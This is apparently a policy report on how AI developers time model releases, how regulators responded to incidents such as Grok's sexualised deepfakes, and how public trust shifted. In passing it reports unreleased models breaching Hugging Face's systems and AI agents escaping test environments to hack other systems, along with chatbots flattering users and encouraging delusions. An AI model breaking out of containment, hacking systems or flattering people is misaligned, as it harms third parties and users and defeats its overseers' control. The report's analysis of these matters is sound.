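OpenAI had delayed other models before GPT-6.1. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of its non-profit board, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's case against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed a model. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, but complains that outsiders don't know when or why the committee used these powers.

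Kolter testified about the delays under oath, so it is fairly certain that they happened. Without knowing their length or cause, however, we can't tell how serious they were. They could be anything from a few days' wait for a missing table to a month of repairs. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work. Under agreements with two state attorneys general, OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, so in principle competition should not affect those decisions.

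In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems. The following month it announced new safeguards and slowed its training while it adopted them, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

GPT-6 Astra came out six days after that restart, but more gradually than most of OpenAI's models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it went first to selected customers in a programme called Daybreak, then to paying subscribers and businesses. OpenAI had said it would restrict the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers, then extend them to people doing defensive work. A staged rollout lets a developer announce a model on time and take longer over the riskiest part.

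Observers disagreed about how much OpenAI had slowed. Constellation Research thought the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace of release. Less than four weeks later, after three new models had come out, Gangwar described OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed". The company's pause in August evidently did not stop it from releasing models in quick succession in September.

Not For Private Gain also gives a reason to think OpenAI was still in a hurry. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to update its safeguards before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. Astra reached that level for hacking before OpenAI made the update. The group concluded that the company was improvising protections when it needed them. OpenAI did add substantial protections before launch, but it had to design them while the finished model awaited release.

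### Promises that depend on rivals

In the same framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

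Anthropic issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. The new version drops that unconditional promise and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe.

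Both companies reason like the firms in the race games, where restraint is worthwhile only if others join in. The reasoning is plausible for severe risks. If a rival already offers anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, one company's refusal prevents fewer attacks. It doesn't apply to most behavioural faults. When ChatGPT encourages someone's delusion, the harm to that person is just as great even if another company's chatbot would have done the same.

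Clauses like these also have an effect before anyone uses them. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, firms race or pace according to what they expect of each other, and a published right to relax safeguards affects those expectations. A rival might avoid cutting corners for fear that others would follow and erase its advantage, or it might feel safer cutting them because it expects others to follow soon. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment at least makes a secret relaxation harder to justify.

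### Slowing down together

If no developer wants to slow down alone, the obvious remedy is an agreement. A statement published in July 2026, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, called for tools to pace frontier AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

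The companies have signed a much weaker agreement. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia accepted four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that even if every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in a race would fall only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster. A voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, since each lab would gain by breaking it. An audit could still improve how released models behave if it covered that behaviour, regardless of its effect on the pace of research.

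Competition law makes a stronger agreement difficult. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists ways developers could cooperate, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, and agreeing in advance to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or divide markets, and an agreed pause resembles a limit on output. Exchanging commercially sensitive information can also raise antitrust problems. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter useful cooperation, and recommends official guidance and new legal protection for safety work. Anthropic asked the US government for such guidance in 2024.

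According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

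Altman's position is easier to defend on behavioural safety than on the pace of frontier development. Developers can exchange tests for flattery or unauthorised actions without agreeing on a release schedule, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from a trial in which they evaluated each other's models. Felstead also lists shared technical standards as a possible form of cooperation. If every large developer ran the same behavioural tests before a launch and published the scores, a company that took an extra month to fix a fault could show customers how the delay had improved the model.

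## How incidents change what regulators demand

If no developer wants to delay a release alone, a government could require all of them to delay, but governments have rarely done so. After an incident, officials usually ask whether the company assessed the risk and built adequate safeguards, and few of the duties they enforce give testers more time. The response to Grok is the best example because authorities in many countries acted on the same incident under different laws.

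### Official action over Grok

Official reaction to Grok's abusive posts in July 2025 was modest. Reuters reported that a Turkish court blocked some of the chatbot's content and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. The sexualised images that Grok began making in large numbers that December drew a much stronger response. Within about a month, governments and regulators in at least eight countries had confirmed action against X and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press's *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*.

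Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January 2026, gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting users, and opened a formal investigation the following Monday (Ofcom, 2026). Part of the case concerns the timing of the release, because the Online Safety Act requires a platform to update its risk assessment before it makes any significant change to its service. If opening Grok's image editor to every X user counts as such a change, and X did it without updating its assessment, then X released the tool earlier than the law allowed, regardless of what users later did with it.

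Ofcom has less power over xAI than over X. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can use it only on their own, it doesn't search the web, and it can't produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot makes. Ofcom could therefore investigate the images people shared on X, but not the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. It was considering only whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography.

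The X case is still open. Ofcom found that users of accounts without a completed age check could see pornography on X under certain conditions (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). This problem was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case for now, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It has promised another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to cut off payments, advertising or access in the UK.

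The European Commission moved at a similar pace. On 8 January it extended an earlier order so that X had to keep all its Grok records until the end of 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). On 26 January it opened a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires a very large platform to send the Commission a risk assessment before it deploys any function that would critically change the platform's risks. The Commission is checking whether X met this obligation, among others (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

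X's risk reports suggest that it gave Grok little thought. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the platform's three annual reports mentioned the chatbot. In one, X called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item" and described the risk as managed. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, so X had to assess it either way. X may have sent a separate assessment before the December launch, but that would be surprising. The Commission had still not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December.

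Privacy regulators asked similar questions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (2026) is examining Grok's design choices and safeguards as well as its use of personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), X's lead privacy regulator for the EU, opened an inquiry on 17 February. PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* reports that French investigators searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk. In the United States, California's Attorney General demanded on 16 January that xAI immediately stop the creation and distribution of the images (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

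Canada has produced the clearest finding about the launch itself. On 11 June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about its potential harm. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes the complaint that the safeguards "should’ve been put in place at the outset, not after the fact". The commissioner recommended that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive protections. This amounts to saying the company should have launched later, but the commissioner can't compel compliance or impose a fine. The companies disputed the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited the tool, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*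 (2026).

A Dutch charity got a binding order much faster by going to court. Offlimits, which works against online sexual abuse, served its summons on 24 February, and the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgement* (2026) followed 30 days later. The judge prohibited Grok from generating or distributing non-consensual nude images and child abuse material in the Netherlands. Each of three companies must pay €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Together they could owe at most €30 million, while SpaceX, xAI's parent company, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a stock-market filing, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports.

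| Authority | Start of case | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | 12 January | Open, limited to illegal content, no findings |
| California Attorney General | Mid-January | Demanded a halt on 16 January; no outcome announced |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | Found a breach on 11 June; cannot enforce it |
| European Commission | 26 January | Undecided |
| ICO, UK | 3 February | No outcome announced |
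| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 17 February | No outcome announced |
| Amsterdam District Court | 24 February | Injunction on 26 March |

X and xAI made their main changes long before any of these authorities reached a conclusion. X announced its block on revealing edits of real people two days after Ofcom opened its case, so the threat of action probably contributed. But the changes were incomplete. In June a Wired investigation, summarised by Clubic, found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. Canada's commissioner also judged the safeguards insufficient that month. No authority that can impose a large fine has yet ruled on whether the changes were enough.

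### State suits against OpenAI

American states have concentrated on how chatbots talk to people. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, and to let independent auditors examine the models at that stage and publish the results without the company's approval. They also asked the companies to publish timetables for responding to harmful outputs and to directly warn users who had received them. Of the official demands described here, this one comes closest to a behavioural safety test that could block a launch, but the letter created no legal duty, and its force came from the possibility of a lawsuit.

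Florida was the first to sue, and in its *Complaint* of 1 June 2026 it accuses OpenAI and Altman of deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance. The state wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. It alleges that the company's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" led to a "careless introduction" of ChatGPT, and that Altman personally chose which features went into production. It also objects to particular designs, such as the memory feature, which was on by default. Florida says this feature drew users further into conversation by reinforcing whatever they had told it.

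Florida's case centres on OpenAI's advertising. The company told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also advertised ChatGPT for healthcare and for running a farm, and the state says those advertisements did not disclose that it could be wrong. The suit depends less on the release schedule than the families' suits do, because a court decides whether an advertisement was deceptive by comparing it with how the product behaved, regardless of how long the company tested it.

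The release schedule matters more to the claim against Altman, because Florida calls his conduct reckless and so has reason to show what he knew when he approved a launch. If the case reaches the exchange of documents, it could reveal when testers raised warnings and when OpenAI made its launch decisions. OpenAI has not published those dates.

Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

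By then OpenAI had moved some way towards supporting regulation. In September its head of global affairs endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). One of them, SB 1119, would require companion chatbots for children and teenagers to have age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of the four in the past, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not mention the lawsuits, which may also have made the company more willing.

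### What the law requires before and after a release

Most of the general laws on advanced AI require a developer to publish or submit documents by the release date. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model when they release it. New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

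| Rule | Before or at release | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published framework; report on each new frontier model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety report to the Commission's AI Office, with up to 15 working days' grace for the full version | First report within 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health |
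| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessment before a very large platform adds a function with a critical effect on its risks | No fixed number of days |
| UK Online Safety Act | New risk assessment before any significant change | Swift removal of illegal content |

The EU code is the only one of these texts that addresses how long testing should last. Companies that sign it agree to give their evaluators adequate time, and it suggests that this means at least 20 working days for most of the serious risks and most kinds of test. The few days that some testers reportedly had with o3 look very short by that standard. But the figure is only a guide, and a developer that has automated its tests could argue that it needs less time. The other rules in the table control the order of events, so a company can launch a model the day after writing its risk assessment, provided that the assessment is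 good enough.

A developer also decides, at least at first, whether it has anything to report. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI collects possible incidents from its monitoring systems, staff, users, regulators and the press, then investigates each one and assesses whether it meets a legal definition. A 15-day deadline is less strict than it sounds if the company interprets that definition narrowly.

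Ordinary misbehaviour mostly falls outside the rules that apply before release. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, on the same scale as OpenAI's framework, though it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The EU code requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI interprets harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, rather than as a chatbot flattering people into bad decisions. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. A model like the GPT-4o of April 2025 could be released under these rules without anyone having to check whether it was sycophantic.

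The EU's reporting duty is broader than SB 53's. One death, or serious harm to one person's mental or physical health, can count as a serious incident if the company finds or reasonably suspects that its model caused it. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot might therefore require a report within ten days in the EU. It would probably not require one under SB 53, which covers incidents with few deaths only in special circumstances, such as loss of control or stolen model weights.

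California has separate rules for companion chatbots. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run them to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to regularly remind children that they are talking to software. SB 1119 would go further, and had passed the legislature when Lehane endorsed it. Neither requires a company to delay a model's release for a set number of days.

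### Government access before release in the United States

Federal officials have come closer to controlling release dates, although they say they don't license models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

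That conclusion is persuasive, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an order. The arrangement's effect on behavioural safety is less clear. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could presumably give the government a model for a week and still take part. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't tell what officials test, whether they look at ordinary misbehaviour at all, or whether an update released a month after the original model goes through the process again.

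According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator that power, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
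- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would affect the schedule most directly, since the launch date would depend partly on an official. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might do more about everyday faults, because a developer would have to pay if its agent deleted a stranger's files, even if nobody regarded the model as a catastrophic risk. But most of that bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the present pace a leading developer would release several generations of models in that time.

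### The planned EU investigations

Rules that apply at release can miss what a model does before then. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since at least October, the Commission had been asking how the two companies contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

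If they are right, a developer could meet every European duty on the day of release and have no obligation to the Commission over an accident during training. If the Commission prevails, companies will have to show that they can control a model long before they choose a launch date. That could lengthen schedules more than any rule about system cards, because a company would have to finish its containment measures before starting some of its tests.

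OpenAI's Lehane has proposed requiring companies to notify an outside organisation promptly if a model under development gets past that organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or information. The proposal follows closely from the breach of Hugging Face and would have applied to it. It covers what companies do after an accident and would not require longer testing before a release.

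### Which rules incidents produced

Most of the rules described above are older than the incidents, although officials often announce a rule soon after a scandal. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024, and the UK passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, three months before the surge of Grok images. Regulators could open cases within weeks in January 2026 because the laws already existed.

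Britain also had two changes in progress before the Grok incident, which made both more urgent. In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image without consent, and the offence came into force on 6 February 2026. On 3 December 2025, almost four weeks before X launched the image editor, the technology secretary told a parliamentary committee that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots.

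The EU's ban on "nudification" systems is more likely to be a result of the incident. The ban was not in the amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the law. Legislators added it in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, doesn't mention Grok, and nudification apps had been a problem for years, so the scandal was probably not the only cause. Still, it seems to have helped add a strict prohibition to a package that otherwise simplified some of the AI Act's duties and postponed others. For example, the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest.

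Under the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, a company may not put an image generator on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making such images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Had the ban applied a year earlier, Grok's image editor would very likely have broken it on the first day. But when the ban took effect, the Commission published only draft guidelines, with comments open until January. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online.

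Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. X already had to assess Grok's risks under the DSA, and if the Commission can't enforce that duty over child abuse material, where the law is clearest, she sees little hope of enforcing it on disputed subjects such as disinformation or addictive design. The record so far supports her. Both the DSA and the Online Safety Act required an assessment before a major change, X launched anyway, and eleven months later neither regulator has said whether X complied. But a breach of a prohibition is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, which is a reason to have both kinds of rule.

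### Whether mandatory review would protect the public

Supporters of mandatory review want someone outside the company to have a say before it releases a model. OpenAI's product managers couldn't overrule a regulator the way they could overrule the testers who disliked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A regulator could also set the pass mark before anyone sees the scores. A rule that binds every developer also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Lehane, writing for OpenAI, makes a version of this argument when he says that the leading laboratories now largely set their own rules and that democratic standards would be better.

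The main objection to required review is that it also delays repairs. Suppose an update would fix a fault that harms 1,000 people a week. During a 30-day review, the fault would harm about 4,300 more people. If a bad update would harm 20,000 people before the developer withdrew it, the review would need a better than 21% chance of stopping such an update to justify the delay. That might be realistic for a new product, but it almost certainly isn't for the small corrections that developers make every week. A rule that made OpenAI wait for permission to undo the sycophantic update would have been absurd.

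A fixed 30-day limit could also cause a rush before the deadline, as it does at the FDA. Officials will also find only the problems they test for. An agency that checked only whether a model helps with biological weapons would have passed GPT-4o in April 2025, and the company could then have told the public that the government had reviewed the model.

The effect on smaller companies depends on who has to comply. A review that costs $2 million takes 0.02% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 20% at one that earns $10 million. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties, and Lehane wants federal rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories. OpenAI would be one of them, so the rules would burden it as well as its rivals. But it already has the staff and documents that such a law would require,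 while a company that grew large enough to be covered would have to start from nothing.

Exempting small developers makes sense for catastrophic risks, since only the largest companies can train the most dangerous models. It makes less sense for behavioural safety, because a small company can build an excessively flattering companion app on somebody else's model, and that app can harm a lonely teenager whatever the company's revenue. Rules for this kind of harm should depend on what a product does and who uses it, as California's companion chatbot laws do.

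The case for mandatory review is therefore strongest for new models and major new features, where there is no earlier version to fall back on and a delay doesn't leave users with a known fault. Grok's image editor is an example, because nobody would have been worse off if X had launched it in February with working filters. Developers should be free to make rollbacks and urgent corrections at once and report them afterwards. Routine updates to a live model are harder to regulate, because they caused some of the incidents that reached the public but also deliver most of the fixes. A fixed set of behavioural tests that takes a day to run would probably suit them better than a month's wait.

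## How incidents change public trust in developers

Customers can lose trust in a company even if no regulator has found that it broke a rule. Their trust is hard to measure, because someone may tell a pollster that they distrust a company and still use its chatbot every day. Experts and investors also judge developers by their own standards. In 2025 and 2026, polls, chatbot usage, and the judgments of experts and investors often conflicted.

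### What Americans tell pollsters

The most useful figures on particular developers come from the polling company Morning Consult, which asks people every day whether they trust various brands to do the right thing. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives each brand's net trust, which is the share of US adults who trust it "a lot" or "some" minus the share who trust it "not much" or "not at all". Average net trust in ten leading AI brands rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026.

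Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with bad news about AI, including layoffs, deepfakes, and mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. But there had also been bad news while trust was rising. Between April and August 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update, Grok praised Hitler, and the Raines sued OpenAI over their son's death. If incidents were the main influence on trust, trust would probably have dropped that summer.

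xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points in the year to April 2026, the largest fall among the ten brands, and all three Grok incidents happened in that year. That looks like a penalty for misbehaviour, but Perplexity, an AI search company, lost 5.4 points without any scandal on that scale. OpenAI lost 2.2 points and Google's Gemini gained 6. Most people also know little about some of these companies. In spring 2026, 80% of adults had no opinion of xAI, which limits how much any incident could change its score.

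Politics also affects trust. OpenAI's reputation score was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats in 2024, but by May 2026 it was 12 points higher among Republicans, according to Axios (2026). In Morning Consult's data, Democrats' average trust in AI brands fell from over 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Both groups had access to the same chatbots, so the models' behaviour can't fully explain these differences. It also doesn't explain why net trust in ChatGPT fell by 6.5 points in Australia over the year but rose by 4.6 in Britain and 11 in Indonesia.

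Polls about AI in general show more negative views. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026 that recruited people at random, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In the largest, Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio was only about two to one in 2021, when Pew asked a slightly different version of the question. Respondents may be thinking of jobs or privacy rather than any developer's mistakes.

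In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In Morning Consult's May survey, only 31% agreed that AI companies were moving too fast, perhaps because that statement was one of many on a list. Neither poll asked whether developers test their models for long enough.

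### Polls before and after an incident

No published poll appears to have measured trust in a developer shortly before and after any of the seven public incidents. The closest is a poll of attitudes to AI, taken before and after a decision to hold back a model. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports that 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September 2026. Between 1 and 5 October, just after news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the figures were 46% and 45%.

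The net change of ten points is large, but chance alone could account for roughly eight of those points if each poll had about 1,000 respondents. Six companies also signed the White House accord on the day the cancellation became public. Navigator did not ask people whether either event had changed their minds.

Morning Consult could make a better comparison because it collects data on each brand continuously, but it would still need large samples. Since most people have no opinion of xAI, comparing 500 people in the week before an incident with 500 in the week after could not reliably detect a change in net trust smaller than about 5.5 points, which is as much as xAI lost in the whole year.

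### How trust recovers in experiments

Experiments isolate the effect of a mistake better because researchers decide who sees it. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 294 South Korean adults three rounds of simulated investment advice. Some participants got bad advice in the second round, and half of them then received an explanation of the error and the adviser's limits.

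Trust fell sharply after the error but soon returned. Between the first and third rounds, it went from 4.50 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale among people who received an explanation, from 4.55 to 4.73 among those who didn't, and from 4.60 to 4.88 among people who saw no error. Han and Ko report that trust recovered significantly more between the second and third rounds among people who received an explanation. But the two groups that saw the error finished almost level, so that group must have started its recovery from a lower point, which makes it hard to know how much the explanation helped. The session took 15 to 20 minutes and nobody lost real money. Some participants believed a human expert was advising them, and their trust followed a similar course, so the pattern may not be specific to AI.

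An apology's form matters as well. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between apologies. They generally preferred the one that explained the mistake. But when the chatbot had suggested careers based on a gender stereotype, they favoured an apology that acknowledged the hurt, and when it had invented a citation, they had no clear preference. The experiment did not measure whether people trusted the chatbot afterwards. It also left out flattery, partly because the researchers wanted mistakes that a user could plausibly notice.

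Apologies and promises seem to restore less trust when failures continue. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with robots in which no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored trust after several failures. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that showing people that a system had improved raised their trust above its starting point. If the same is true of companies, xAI's promises after the first Grok incident of 2025 would have done little for public trust by the third.

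Researchers distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity, such as dishonesty. *When Robots Say No* describes a robot experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting an integrity problem repaired it worst. Ashktorab and colleagues, however, cite research that found explanations preserved more trust when they accepted responsibility. A developer that overrode a warning therefore has some reason to present the resulting incident as a technical accident, but it risks looking dishonest as well as careless if former employees later contradict that account.

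### Why use is weak evidence of trust

Chatbot use has clearly grown, even though people's answers to pollsters suggested it would stagnate. In Morning Consult's surveys, the share of Americans who used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after trust began to fall. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion across all its products, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

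People may keep using an unreliable chatbot because they don't notice its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. The participants did not know that some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

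When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. The questions were deliberately hard, so people would probably catch more errors on familiar subjects. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or a marriage is never told the correct answer, and may go on relying on bad advice.

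Some users know that chatbots make mistakes and adjust how they use them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering made-up answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Many trusted a chatbot only for some purposes. Counts of weekly users don't capture this, because they include people who use ChatGPT to tidy up emails but would never ask it about medicine.

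A company's total user count can hide departures. If 80 million of 800 million users left in disgust and 480 million new ones joined, the company would report 1.2 billion users. Some of those who stayed would have had little choice, because their employer had chosen the product or their work already depended on it.

### The reaction to GPT-5

In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. It validated people less and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. A Digiday article said OpenAI had underestimated people's emotional loyalty to particular models.

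These complaints do not show that most users wanted flattery. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and a group that size can produce many complaints. The most vocal users in April, who complained that ChatGPT flattered them too much, were probably different people.

OpenAI nevertheless made concessions. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Turley's "Code Orange" came the same month and included a complaint about the safer chatbot and a target for daily users.

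The announcement is good evidence that the head of ChatGPT thought the safer model was less appealing, but weaker evidence that he was right. The newspaper does not report what data he had, and rivals were improving at the same time. Safety and appeal need not conflict as directly as he implied. A chatbot can be friendly and still tell a user that a business plan is bad, although developers have to check that training it to be warmer does not also make it more likely to agree with users.

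### Whether customers reward safer behaviour

Customers sometimes leave a developer on principle, but the best-documented case was about a contract. In late February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours later. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports estimates from the app tracker Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on 28 February from the day before. Downloads of ChatGPT fell 13%, while downloads of Claude rose 51%. Claude soon became the most popular app in the country, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

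A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls, which could still be few people. If one user in 2,000 normally deleted the app each day, about one in 500 did so that Saturday. The episode still shows that customers can switch quickly when they understand the issue and have an obvious alternative. Neither condition holds when an update makes a chatbot flatter its users, because many won't notice the fault and can't easily tell whether a rival's chatbot is better.

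Grok's growth suggests that a developer can go through a scandal without losing many users. Fortune (2026) reported in February, weeks after the surge of sexualised images, that Grok had reached a record 15.2% of the chatbot app market, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Its availability on X and improvements to the model may explain much of that growth. Some people may also have come for the permissive image tools, in which case the weak safeguards helped Grok gain users.

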